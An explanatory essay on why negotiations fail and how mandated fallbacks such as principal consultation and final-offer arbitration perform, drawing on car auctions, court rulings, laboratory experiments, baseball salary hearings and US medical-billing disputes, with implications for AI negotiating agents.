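A failed negotiation is only a loss if the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Nobody records those values, so Larsen inferred them from people's behavior. The bidding gives a good estimate of the distribution of buyers' values. A seller who accepts $6,000 can't value the car at more than that, and one who ends the talks over a bid of $6,000 can't value it at much less. Tens of thousands of such decisions put upper and lower bounds on the distribution of sellers' values, without assuming anything about how skillfully each side bargained.

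About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they still didn't trade, so about half or more of the failures were missed deals that could have benefited both sides. These missed deals lost 17% to 23% of the available gains for dealers' cars, and 12% to 20% for cars from large institutions.

These sellers could have accepted any price they liked, so their failures came from how people bargained. The phone calls allowed deals that the reserve prices would have blocked, but they didn't stop a seller from asking for too much or a buyer from leaving too early. Requiring an AI agent to consult its principal should have the same weakness if the principal then bluffs.

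Private information explains little of the loss. In the earlier example with evenly spread values, even the best possible procedure lost 16% of the gains because of it. Larsen estimates that in the car market this unavoidable loss is only $9 to $59 per negotiation, because the trades that the best procedure misses are barely worth making. The actual negotiations did worse than the best procedure by $377 to $1,123 for dealers' cars and $223 to $834 for institutions' cars.

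Alternating offers by phone may be a poor procedure, or the dealers may have fallen into a wasteful way of using it. The benchmark may also be unrealistic, because whoever runs the ideal procedure has to know how both sides' values are distributed, and real traders need rules they can understand. An online platform with records of thousands of similar negotiations might be able to estimate those distributions, and software agents can follow more complicated rules than a car dealer on the phone would accept. A fallback for price negotiations could therefore improve outcomes more than the theory alone would suggest.

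Some of the loss depends on who carries the messages. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, compared the employees who mediate these calls across tens of thousands of negotiations. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones, so if a weak mediator closed 60 negotiations out of 100, a strong one would close about 73. They did this by helping the two sides agree faster, not by urging people who disagreed to keep going.

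This is encouraging for software, since an intermediary with no power over the price can still prevent many failures. It also makes the choice of intermediary more important, because a platform that uses one AI model for every call would repeat that model's habits in all of them, whereas an auction house employs a mix of good and bad mediators.

### When the pay scheme sets the limit

Car salespeople often bargain under a stricter limit than the dealership's own. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, report that most salespeople at American dealerships earned a commission of 25% to 30% of the gross profit on each car, measured from the manufacturer's invoice price. That price overstated the dealership's cost, because manufacturers typically paid back 2% or 3% of it after the sale and also offered various rebates.

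Suppose the invoice price is $20,000 and the manufacturer returns 3%, or $600, to the dealership. If a customer will pay at most $19,700, the dealership would still make $300 before its running costs. But the salesperson would earn no commission, and so has no reason to agree. The customer leaves without a car, even though nobody has forbidden the sale.

An owner may prefer this arrangement even though it loses customers. In one numerical example from Cai and Cont's model, a minimum price blocks 39% of deals and destroys about 16% of the surplus, but it raises the seller's expected payoff by more than 65% because the remaining customers pay more. The example assumes that customers know about the contract and that the seller can't change it. Evidence that rigid limits waste deals therefore probably won't be enough to persuade a principal to give them up.

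### Courts that want the decision-maker in the room

American judges regularly deal with representatives who have too little authority to settle. At a settlement conference, each side's lawyer may arrive with a limit and have to call an office for approval to go beyond it. Many judges try to prevent this by ordering each party to send someone with full settlement authority.

In *G. Heileman Brewing v. Joseph Oat* (1989), a federal magistrate ordered the Oat company to send a representative with full authority to settle to a settlement conference, alongside its lawyers. Oat sent only lawyers, with instructions not to pay any money, and the court fined it nearly $6,000 to cover the other parties' expenses. A narrowly divided appeals court upheld the penalty. The majority explained that full authority does not oblige anyone to settle on the other side's terms, but that the representative must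 hold a position that allows them to commit the company and must come prepared to consider a settlement.

A principal who attends and refuses every offer can meet that standard, but an agent with a rigid mandate doesn't, even if its limit is reasonable. An agent who can't go below $960 can't accept $940 however good the argument that it's fair, though the seller, whose next best offer is $900, might listen to that argument.

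Judge Frank Easterbrook objected in dissent that few companies have a person who fits the majority's description. Heileman wanted $4 million, and a decision that large belongs to a board of directors. Oat's lawyer could discuss the case, recommend a settlement to the company and even agree to terms that cost it no money. Easterbrook thought the magistrate's real complaint was that Oat didn't want to pay. A judge often can't tell a representative who lacks authority from a principal who has already decided, and the opposing agent in the machine sale has the same difficulty.

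The federal government has a stronger case for an exception, because it is party to so many lawsuits and only a few senior officials can approve its larger settlements. In *In re Stone* (1993), it challenged a trial judge's standing order that required someone with full settlement authority to attend every settlement conference. The appeals court agreed that judges can issue such an order, but held that this judge should not have applied it routinely to the government. Central approval keeps settlements consistent across districts and makes politically accountable officials responsible for them. Those officials could not do their jobs if they had to prepare for and attend every conference.

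The court suggested trying milder steps first. The judge can first ask whether the local United States Attorney has enough authority to settle the case and, if so, require that person to attend or be available by telephone. Otherwise, the judge can order the senior official to study the case beforehand and stay near a phone during the conference. The judge should demand that the official attend in person only if the official fails to respond in time.

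Both courts reasoned from how negotiations work and cited no measured effect on settlement rates. The closest thing to a measurement is RAND's 1996 evaluation of case management in the federal courts, which found that cases ended sooner where judges required litigants to attend settlement conferences or be available by telephone. Because the evaluation grouped the two together, it gives some support to keeping the principal within reach but none to the stricter requirement of attending in person. The finding also concerns how long cases took, not whether they ended in good settlements.

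A company that runs thousands of AI negotiations at once is in much the same position as the government in *Stone*. Its agents can attend every negotiation at almost no cost, but the purchasing manager who can approve exceptions still has only so many hours in a day. The court's sequence would suit such a company fairly well. The agent would settle what falls within its limits and send the manager a summary of the remaining cases before the last round, so that a call at that point takes minutes rather than hours. The manager's answer would still depend on an accurate summary, which a judge at a settlement conference can check by asking the other side's lawyer.

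## Records and experiments on final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator can decide a dispute, whereas a judge at a settlement conference can only press the two sides to agree. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any terms, while in final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged. Either could serve as a mandated fallback for AI agents, and people have used both for decades, mostly in disputes over pay.

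The case for final-offer arbitration starts from the fact that conventional arbitration can discourage concessions. Suppose the agents in the machine sale are stuck at $960 and $940, and the arbitrator will split the difference. As with a coin toss between the last two offers, any concession by the seller's agent then lowers the price its principal can expect, and a higher demand of, say, $980 raises it. An agent that expects such an arbitrator should therefore concede nothing. This is the original form of the chilling effect. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, recounts a much-disputed claim by Borchardt that this happened across Germany in the late 1920s. By this account, unions demanded excessive wages, employers offered no increase at all, and arbitrators awarded about half of what the unions wanted.

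Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed forbidding the arbitrator to compromise between the two final offers. An arbitrator who must choose between $980 and $940 may well choose $940, so each agent has a reason to make the more moderate offer. If both fear losing, they may settle before the arbitrator chooses.

### How far apart the final offers should be

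Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out which offers the two sides should submit. The arbitrator has an ideal price and picks the offer closer to it, but the two sides can only guess that price. For the machine, suppose both sides expect this price to follow a normal distribution with a mean of $950 and a standard deviation *σ* of $10, which puts it between $940 and $960 about two thirds of the time.

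Let *s* be the seller's offer, *b* the buyer's, and *m* the midpoint between them. The arbitrator chooses the buyer's offer if the ideal price is below *m*, which has probability *F*(*m*). The average price is therefore

*b* · *F*(*m*) + *s* · (1 − *F*(*m*))

The seller picks *s* to make this as high as possible, and the buyer picks *b* to make it as low as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero, with *f* as the density of the ideal price, gives

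1 − *F*(*m*) = (*s* − *b*) · *f*(*m*) / 2 and *F*(*m*) = (*s* − *b*) · *f*(*m*) / 2

The right-hand sides are the same, so *F*(*m*) must be one half. The midpoint is then $950, each offer wins half the time, and the gap between them is

*s* − *b* = 1 / *f*(950) = *σ*√(2π) ≈ 2.5*σ*

With *σ* = $10, the gap is about $25 and the offers are about $937 and $963. If the seller raised its offer by a dollar, it would gain a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. But the midpoint would rise by 50 cents, which lowers the seller's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Because losing costs the seller $25, it would also lose 50 cents on average, which cancels the gain and leaves it no reason to raise its offer.

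The table shows how other offers would do if the buyer stays at $937.

| Seller's final offer | Chance that it wins | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| $950 | 73% | $946.70 |
| $963 | 50% | $950.00 |
| $980 | 19% | $945.60 |
| $1,000 | 3% | $939.40 |

An extreme demand backfires because the arbitrator almost always picks the other side's offer. But the offers still don't meet in the middle. If both sides offered $950, the seller could ask for $955 instead. The arbitrator would choose that offer in 40% of cases, and in the others the seller would get $950 anyway. So the seller gains $2 on average and risks nothing, and the buyer has the same reason to offer less.

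The gap shrinks if the arbitrator is more predictable. At *σ* = $1, the offers are only $2.50 apart, and both principals know they will end up close to $950, so they might as well settle there. Crawford objected in 1979 that such negotiators reveal what they think the arbitrator wants, not what they want themselves. That would hurt a buyer who needs the machine unusually badly, or two principals who could have found terms that suit both better than the standard ones.

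In Farber's model, the more risk-averse side submits a more moderate offer, so it wins more often but gets less when it wins. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* also shows that settlements reached before the hearing are skewed against that side. A company that buys a thousand machines a year can average out its wins and losses, but somebody selling their only machine may not be able to, so this fallback would probably favour the company.

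Binding arbitration can also force a party into a deal that is worse for it than leaving without one. If the seller's reservation value is $960 and the buyer's is $940, an award of $963 leaves the seller $3 better off and the buyer $23 worse off than no deal. The experiments and records on arbitration provide little evidence about this risk, because the parties in them nearly always had something to gain from a deal or could not do without one. For example, a city can't stop employing police officers because it dislikes their pay demand.

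### When both sides expect to win

If arbitration costs money and gives both sides the same average result as a settlement, they should always settle. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, examine a simple reason why they often don't, which is that each side expects the arbitrator to favour it. For two sides that don't mind risk, the range of prices that both prefer to arbitration has the width

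(*C<sub>s</sub>* + *C<sub>b</sub>*) − (*E<sub>s</sub>* − *E<sub>b</sub>*)

where *C<sub>s</sub>* and *C<sub>b</sub>* are the two sides' costs of arbitration, and *E<sub>s</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* are the prices that seller and buyer expect from it.

In a 1983 experiment that Bazerman and Farber cite, negotiators gave their own final offer a 68% chance of winning on average, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. If the principals in the machine sale were equally optimistic, the seller would expect a price of $954.50 from the arbitrator and the buyer would expect $945.50. With costs of $8 each, they could still settle anywhere from $946.50 to $953.50. With costs of $4 each, no price would satisfy both, and they would go to arbitration, which would cost them $8 together.

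Optimism is therefore more likely to lead parties to arbitrate instead of settling when arbitration is cheap. Software should make arbitration much cheaper, so even slightly overoptimistic AI agents might use it constantly.

### Dispute rates in the laboratory

Experiments after Bazerman and Farber's work mostly found that people settle less often under final-offer than under conventional arbitration, though the two had taken the opposite to be well known.

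*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; journal version 1992) replaced the arbitrator with a computer, which drew its ideal award at random from the same distribution under conventional and final-offer arbitration. Without arbitration, participants who failed to agree lost everything, and 11.2% of negotiations ended this way, according to Kritikos's summary. With conventional arbitration, the dispute rate was 33.8%. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration with the same distribution of awards. Disputes under conventional arbitration also became rarer when awards were less predictable, which suggests that uncertainty pushes people to settle, as Stevens assumed.

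The comparison was flawed because participants under conventional arbitration saw 100 of the arbitrator's past awards, while those under final-offer arbitration saw past pairs of offers and which one had won. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, points out that the second list may have made the arbitrator look more predictable. Dickinson gave everyone the same list of 100 ideal awards and had 48 pairs of students bargain over $2 in each of 20 short rounds. Disputes were again least common without arbitration, and less common under conventional than under final-offer arbitration. But the difference between the two systems was modest, and statistically significant in only one of three tests.

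Dickinson also tested a hybrid, which led to the most disputes of all. Under its rules, if the arbitrator's ideal award lies between the two final offers, the closer offer wins, and otherwise the arbitrator imposes the ideal award. In theory, this makes both sides offer exactly the expected award, leaving them nothing to dispute, but the final offers were no closer together than under ordinary final-offer rules.

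Optimism could explain this. In related experiments, Dickinson asked 30 pairs what they expected the arbitrator's ideal to be. The side that wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and the side that wanted a high one expected 524. A platform that publishes its past awards therefore can't assume that both sides will draw the same conclusion from them, at least when the readers are people.

Farber's formula predicts final offers 2.5 standard deviations apart, and in the experiments Dickinson reviews the average gap was about that size. The match may be partly a coincidence, because participants made similar offers under rules for which the theory predicts different ones.

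#### Filing before or after the talks

In most of this work, the sides submitted their final offers only after talks had failed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) also tested the reverse order, in which both sides file offers and then have a last chance to settle. This order is the default under American Arbitration Association rules, which have the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing.

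One participant in each pair had a claim against the other and knew whether it was strong or weak. The other knew only that one claim in three was strong, and could make a single settlement offer. Across 1,530 negotiations, 41% ended in a dispute under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, 56% did when the sides filed their final offers after the talks, and 37% when they filed them before. The difference between 41% and 37% could easily be chance, but 56% is well above both.

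Participants seem to have found it hard to work out a good settlement offer when final offers were filed afterward. Under conventional arbitration, a weak claim was worth $1.75 on average and a hearing cost each side 75 cents, so a claimant with a weak case should have accepted any offer of at least $1.00. With filing last, the lowest acceptable offer was $1.80. If the claimant refused a low offer, the other side would conclude that the claim was strong and file a generous final offer, which would benefit a claimant with a weak case. Few people foresee this, and 35% of settlement offers with filing last were too low for even a weak claimant to accept, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. Software could calculate the $1.80, so AI agents might avoid many of these disputes.

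Filing first helps because the offers carry information. A claimant with a weak case can bluff by filing a high figure, but it risks going to arbitration with an offer that will probably lose. In a companion experiment, where the better-informed side made the settlement demand, filing first again led to fewer disputes than filing last, but this time conventional arbitration had the lowest dispute rate.

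#### Arbitrators who can be influenced

Kritikos objects that a computer drawing random awards rules out the behaviour that worried Stevens, because nobody can sway a random draw by refusing to concede. Kritikos therefore used graduate students as arbitrators and showed them the complete record of offers. Fifty pairs of students bargained under each system over a sum worth about €13. From the third round on, each round cost them about 4% of that sum, and so did going to the arbitrator.

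Without arbitration, 8% of pairs ended in a dispute and got nothing. The dispute rate was 34% under conventional arbitration and 14% under final-offer arbitration. When a greedy negotiator met a moderate one under conventional arbitration, two thirds of the pairs went to the arbitrator, who nearly always imposed a compromise that gave the greedy side more than half. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator chose the more equal offer every time.

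| Experiment | Arbitrator | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Computer | 11% | 34% | About 10 points above the comparable conventional version |
| Kritikos | Graduate students | 8% | 34% | 14% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Computer | Not tested | 41% | 56% if filing last, 37% if filing first |

The chilling effect therefore seems to have two causes. First, people lose less from a dispute when it goes to arbitration, so they are less anxious to avoid one. This appears in every experiment that included a version without arbitration, and final-offer arbitration does not remove it. Second, people hope to pull the arbitrator's compromise towards themselves. Final-offer arbitration addresses this only if the arbitrator could have been swayed.

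Professional arbitrators probably fall somewhere between the students and the computer. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1984) gave practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases and found that they judged the fairness of an award by much the same standard under both systems. In *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber found that the parties' offers influence conventional awards, but that arbitrators give the offers less weight when they are far apart. A seller might gain a little by asking for $980, but asking for $5,000 would make the arbitrator ignore the offers and look at the facts.

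A platform could take this into account when choosing its arbitrator. A program that sets the price from market data and never sees the offers is like the computer in the experiments, and final-offer rules would add little. A language model that reads the whole negotiation is more like Kritikos's students. For such a model, final-offer rules look like the safer choice, although the evidence is one experiment with 50 pairs per system, in which an equal split was the obvious fair answer. Crawford's objection also applies to that experiment. The share of equal splits rose from less than half without arbitration to 80% under final-offer arbitration, as if people were bargaining towards whatever the arbitrator would pick.

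Arbitration can reduce waste even when it increases the number of disputes. In Kritikos's experiment, disputes without arbitration destroyed 8% of the money. Conventional arbitration led to four times as many disputes, but each cost only 4% of the sum, or 1.3% overall, not counting the extra rounds. Conventional arbitration would have been the better system unless a hearing cost almost a quarter of the amount at stake. However, this comparison assumes the experiment's high losses from disagreement and leaves out principals who respond to a fallback by setting tougher mandates.

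### Baseball salaries and the clubs that stop talking

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salaries since 1974. It covers players with a few years of service who aren't yet free to negotiate with other clubs. A player and club who haven't agreed on the coming season's salary must exchange proposed figures by a deadline each January. If they still don't agree, a panel of three arbitrators holds a hearing and chooses one of the two figures.

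Most cases settle before a hearing. About 150 players settled on the day of the 2026 deadline, according to *3 takeaways from arbitration deadline* (2026), an article on the league's website. Eighteen exchanged figures, and 12 went to a hearing. Players won eight of those hearings, according to the Associated Press (2026), which counts 362 wins for clubs and 278 for players since 1974.

The pitcher Tarik Skubal asked for $32 million and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million, the largest gap in the history of baseball salary arbitration. The panel only had to decide whether Skubal was worth more or less than the midpoint of $25.5 million, and it awarded him the $32 million. If both sides filed as Farber's model recommends, the $13 million gap implies that their uncertainty about the panel's valuation had a standard deviation of about $5.2 million. That is plausible for a case with so few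 precedents. The Tigers' figure was just below the arbitration record for a pitcher and Skubal's was just above the record for any player, so much depended on which record the panel thought was the better comparison.

Other hearings were over far less money. Dylan Lee asked for $2.2 million, the Atlanta Braves offered $2 million, and Lee won. Calvin Faucher asked for $2.05 million, the Miami Marlins offered $1.8 million, and Faucher lost. If Lee and the Braves had settled at the midpoint, each would have given up $100,000 compared with winning, and they would have avoided a hearing at which the club argues that its own player is worth less than he asked for.

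Such hearings make more sense if the club has a policy to protect. Some clubs, known as "file-and-trial" clubs, refuse to discuss a one-year salary once the two sides have exchanged figures. Hall (2026), in *18 arbitration-eligible players fail to reach settlements ahead of 2026 deadline*, names the Toronto Blue Jays as one. Their pitcher Eric Lauer asked for $5.75 million, the club offered $4.4 million, and Lauer lost at the hearing.

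A file-and-trial club gives its negotiators a rigid mandate with a fallback. They can bargain freely until the deadline, and after that the panel decides. If the club regularly settled at the midpoint after filing, a player could gain $100,000 by filing a figure $200,000 higher, which is the reward for extreme demands that Stevens wanted to remove. Because the club always goes to the hearing instead, the player has a reason to file a figure that can win, or to settle before the deadline.

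Because a file-and-trial club stops negotiating once the figures are filed, some deals fail needlessly. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, the dispute rate was 56% when the parties couldn't talk after filing and 37% when they could. The difference is probably smaller in baseball, because both sides know the player's statistics and what similar players earn. But the two sides may see from the filed figures that they are only $200,000 apart, and a file-and-trial club doesn't let its negotiators use that information to settle.

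File-and-trial clubs allow some exceptions. Hall mentions multiyear contracts and one-year contracts with an option for a second year. These let the two sides reach a deal by changing what it covers, while the club still refuses to move on a one-year salary. An AI agent could have a similar clause. After filing, the seller's agent might refuse any lower price for the machine alone but still consider an offer that includes a service contract. The clause would need careful wording, since an option that nobody expects to use could disguise a price cut.

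One hearing can also affect others. According to an earlier Associated Press report, the panel that heard pitcher Edwin Uceta's case on January 29 kept its decision sealed for about a week so that it would not influence pitcher Graham Ashcraft's hearing. A platform that arbitrates many similar sales at once would have to decide whether agents in one case may see the result of another.

The win counts are limited evidence of arbitrator bias. A side with an even chance in each case would win eight or more out of 12 about one time in five. The clubs' lead since 1974 is too large to be luck, but it doesn't prove that the arbitrators favour clubs. Players may file figures that are too ambitious. Dickinson cites a study of baseball by Farmer and colleagues in which inexperienced negotiators were more optimistic, and a club goes through this process far more often than any player does. Clubs may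 also settle the cases they expect to lose. Only unsettled cases reach a panel, so nobody can tell from the hearings alone how it would have decided the other 150.

### Police officers, firefighters and the habit of arbitration

American states introduced arbitration for public employees mainly to prevent strikes. Bazerman and Farber report that by 1981, ten states had laws prescribing conventional arbitration for at least some of these workers, and another ten had laws prescribing final-offer arbitration.

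New Jersey used both final-offer and conventional arbitration for its police. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom found that the unions won a high proportion of the final-offer cases, although the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional cases. Farber's model suggests that the unions won often because they were cautious and made modest final offers. Consistent with this explanation, Ashenfelter and Bloom also found, according to Kritikos, that wages rose less under final-offer than under conventional arbitration. In baseball, the side with the better record may likewise be the one that makes more cautious offers.

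In Ashenfelter and Bloom's data, about one in three wage negotiations ended in arbitration, close to the rate in the laboratory. They found fewer disputes under final-offer than under conventional arbitration, which supports Stevens and contradicts most of the experiments with computers. Dickinson suspects that final-offer arbitration succeeded in some places because the people running it modified the strict rules. Another reason may be that the arbitrators were human and the parties could influence them. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody assigned the systems at random, and a state or union may have ended up with its system because of how its earlier negotiations had gone.

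Even deciding which system applied can be difficult. Currie and McConnell concluded in 1991 that arbitration made disputes in the Canadian public sector more frequent. Gunderson and colleagues replied in 1996 that the study had misclassified the procedure for more than 30% of its negotiations, but that its main results held after correction. The chilling effect therefore has reasonably good support outside the laboratory, at least when arbitration is compared with no arbitration.

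Critics also feared that negotiators would become dependent on arbitration. In 1963 W. Willard Wirtz, then the US Secretary of Labor, called it a habit-forming release from the duty to bargain seriously, and others called this dependence the narcotic effect. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. In 1981 Butler and Ehrenberg reanalysed police and firefighter negotiations and found that parties that had used the procedure before were more likely to use it again in the early years, but less likely to later. Lester studied police and firefighters in New Jersey from 1978 to 1987 and found that they increasingly reached agreement without an award. Lester attributed this mainly to both sides having come to understand the system and each other better.

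Repeated use of arbitration can also look like a habit when it isn't one. Suppose half of all cities have good relations with their police union and go to arbitration 10% of the time, the other half have bad relations and go 50% of the time, and going to arbitration doesn't change these rates. Then 43% of the cities that went to arbitration last time will go again, compared with 24% of those that settled. Bolton and Katok note that some bargaining pairs dispute far more than others, both in the field and in the laboratory.

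Their own experiment avoids this problem by assigning pairs to one system or the other. Twenty-five pairs bargained without arbitration and 25 with conventional arbitration, and each pair stayed together for 12 rounds. Without arbitration, the dispute rate fell from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the last six. With arbitration, it fell from 37% to 22%. Pairs in both groups got better at agreeing, so arbitration was not addictive in Wirtz's sense, but the dispute rate fell by only 40% with arbitration, compared with 63% without it.

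Bolton and Katok attribute the improvement to past disputes. After a failure, pairs moderated their opening demands, but more slowly when an arbitrator had made the failure less damaging. Past settlements had no measurable effect. An AI agent that starts each negotiation with the same instructions and no memory of earlier disputes can't improve in this way unless its principal or vendor reads the records and changes the mandate.

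## The record of arbitration in American medical billing

About a dozen baseball salaries go to a hearing each year. American doctors, hospitals and health insurers have filed more than five million payment disputes under similar rules since April 2022, according to *Federal Rule Takes Aim at Health Care Bureaucracy* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the system. These disputes are probably the largest recent record of a mandated fallback.

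The disputes arise under the No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. Health insurers have contracts with some providers (doctors, hospitals and air ambulance companies) but not with others. Patients in an emergency room can't easily check whether the provider treating them has a contract with their insurer, and they used to risk a large bill if it didn't. The law limits what the patient pays and leaves the provider and the insurer to settle the rest.

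### From first payment to binding choice

The insurer first sends the provider a payment or a notice that it will pay nothing. The current regulation, in the Federal Register's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations; Correction* (2026), gives the two sides 30 business days to open a negotiation, which lasts another 30 business days. If they don't agree, either can file for arbitration within the next four business days. They pick an arbitrator from a list of approved companies, or the government picks one at random. Each side pays the government an administrative fee ($115 in 2025). By law, the loser also pays the arbitrator's fee.

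The arbitrator first checks that the dispute is eligible. Each side then submits a final offer, and the arbitrator chooses one. The arbitrator must consider the qualifying payment amount, which is roughly the insurer's median contract price for the same service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Other factors include the provider's training, how ill the patient was, and past contracts between the two sides. The decision is binding, and courts can review it only in narrow cases such as fraud. If one side fails to submit an offer or pay its fees, the arbitrator must choose the other side's offer.

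No dispute can stay deadlocked for long under these rules, because the procedure doesn't need both sides to cooperate. But unlike the seller in the machine sale, who can keep the machine, the provider has already treated the patient, so a provider that gives up has accepted the insurer's price. The record therefore provides no evidence about leaving cleanly without a deal, or about cases where no price is acceptable to both sides. Congress also imposed the fallback on both sides, whereas two principals who send AI agents would have to agree to one.

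### A fallback that became routine

When the government designed the federal arbitration system for surprise medical bills in 2021, it expected 22,232 disputes a year, according to MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections*. Providers and insurers filed 115 times as many in 2025. The figures below come from CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* for the first half of 2025 and from its next edition for the second half.

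| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Disputes closed | 1,349,343 | 1,449,900 |
| Closed by a decision on payment | 80% | 79% |
| Closed as ineligible | 17% | 19% |
| Settled, withdrawn or closed for administrative reasons | About 3% | About 2% |
| Decisions won by providers | 88% | 85% |
| Decisions made by default | 22% | 17% |
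| Disputes filed by the ten largest filers | 69% | 66% |

The settlement row is all closures minus decisions and ineligible cases. It includes cases in which neither side paid, so the true settlement rate after filing is lower still. Yet both sides had good reason to settle. Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, put total fees for the first half of 2025 at $844 million, or about $710 per dispute filed.

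These numbers leave out bills that the two sides settled before anyone filed and first payments that providers accepted. Nobody had to report those to the government, so the share of disagreements that reach arbitration is unknown and could be small. Texas has its own system for some insurance plans. It had more than 500,000 cases in its latest reporting year, and Hoadley and colleagues note that about two thirds of them settled during the 30-day negotiation period.

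The fees are waste, but most of the money at stake only moves from one side to the other. The awards added an estimated $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed for disputes closed in 2025, or about 63 cents for every $100 of plan costs (Atta, 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). Georgetown researchers put the system's extra costs at $22 billion (Parduhn, 2026, *No Surprises dispute resolution has generated $22B in extra costs, research finds*), but specialty providers dispute that figure.

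### What a fixed benchmark earns

Insurers often tie their offers to the benchmark. In 2024 their offers were at or below it in about 47% of disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025). Arbitrators usually choose an offer above the benchmark. They did so in 87% of decisions in the second half of 2025, and MoneyGeek calculates that the median winning offer from 2023 to 2025 was 390% of the benchmark.

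Farber's model of final-offer arbitration shows why a fixed offer does badly. Suppose the benchmark for a service is $1,000, but both sides expect the arbitrator's ideal price to be around $2,000, with a standard deviation of $200. If both sides make their best offers under the model, the insurer offers about $1,750 and the provider about $2,250. Each wins half the time, and the average price is $2,000.

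If the insurer always offers $1,000 and the provider knows it, the provider's best offer rises to about $2,560. The provider still wins 86% of the time, because an ideal price of $2,000 is closer to $2,560 than to $1,000. The average price is about $2,350, so the rigid rule costs the insurer $350 a case. The provider can ask for more and win more often because the insurer no longer makes moderate offers.

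The example produces a win rate close to the real one, but other explanations fit too. Providers choose which bills to dispute and presumably pick those they expect to win. About half of insurers' offers were above the benchmark, so many insurers don't follow a strict rule. The data also don't show how much authority insurers' staff have.

A fixed benchmark may also be profitable despite the losses. If the arbitrator charges $400, a disputed bill costs the insurer in the example about $2,810 on average, including fees, while an undisputed bill costs $1,000. The rule then saves money compared with paying $2,000 for every bill, as long as providers dispute fewer than about 55% of bills. An insurer could therefore lose nearly every arbitration and still have no reason to change its instructions.

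Final-offer arbitration doesn't always favour providers this much. Hoadley and colleagues report that providers won about 81% of cases in New York's own system, 66% in New Jersey's, 60% in Washington's and 45% in Virginia's, compared with 85% in the federal system in 2024. The insurer Anthem attributes Virginia's result to clearer rules and guidance from state officials. The state systems may also handle different kinds of bills, and Virginia's had only 252 cases in a year.

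#### Losing by default

Providers won about nine in ten of the default decisions in 2025, which means insurers lost roughly 390,000 cases that year by failing to submit an offer or pay the fees in time. The Congressional Research Service found that providers had won 57% of default decisions in 2023 and 83% in 2024, and it takes the increase as a sign that insurers were engaging less with the process.

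A default rule is attractive for AI agents because it prevents either side from stalling. But under such a rule a party can lose a case by missing a message, and it rewards a side for filing more cases than the other can answer. A platform that adopted one would probably need to limit how many cases one principal can open at once, or provide an easy way to correct an honest failure to respond.

### Each side's account

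Insurers accuse providers, and the companies that file on their behalf, of flooding the system with ineligible claims to collect awards by default. *No Surprises Act IDR Disputes* (DeFreitas, 2025) describes a survey by two insurers' associations in which insurers considered about 39% of disputes ineligible. Arbitrators agreed in only 17% to 19% of cases in 2025.

The arbitrators' figure could be too low. CMS acknowledges in its *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) that arbitrators often receive no pay for checking eligibility, which gives them a reason to accept doubtful cases. In a lawsuit that Hoadley and colleagues describe, Anthem alleges that SCP Health, a company that staffs emergency rooms, filed 954 disputes in a single day, of which 943 were ineligible. Anthem lost 329 of the ineligible disputes anyway, and paid an extra $340,000 plus $182,000 in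 fees. As of March 2026, Hoadley and colleagues knew of no court decision in any of the insurers' lawsuits.

Providers reply that insurers calculate the benchmark too low, sometimes below what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would pay. A low first payment makes arbitration worthwhile for many more bills. Providers also say that insurers rarely answer their requests to negotiate, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Detailed Summary Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule* (2026). Some insurers also don't pay after losing. Hoadley and colleagues count nearly 1,600 complaints to CMS about late payment up to September 2024. Courts have almost always held that providers can't sue to enforce an award.

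Both accounts can be true, and each side's behaviour may encourage the other's. Low first payments give providers a reason to file in bulk. Insurers that receive thousands of notices have little time to negotiate over each one, and their silence makes filing more profitable. Past awards also influence new demands. CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has paid them before, so a provider that accepts a low settlement may weaken its next case.

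### Bulk filing and automation

Three companies (HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health) filed 44% of all disputes in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the second. HaloMD, which specialises in arbitration for providers, grew from 1% of disputed items in 2023 to 22% of disputes in the second quarter of 2025, according to Hoadley and colleagues. Such a company can spread the cost of learning the procedure over hundreds of thousands of cases, and it can file whenever the expected award exceeds the fees. Insurers almost never file. Becker's reports in *Providers won 88% of No Surprises IDR determinations in early 2025* that they started only 131 disputes in the first half of 2025.

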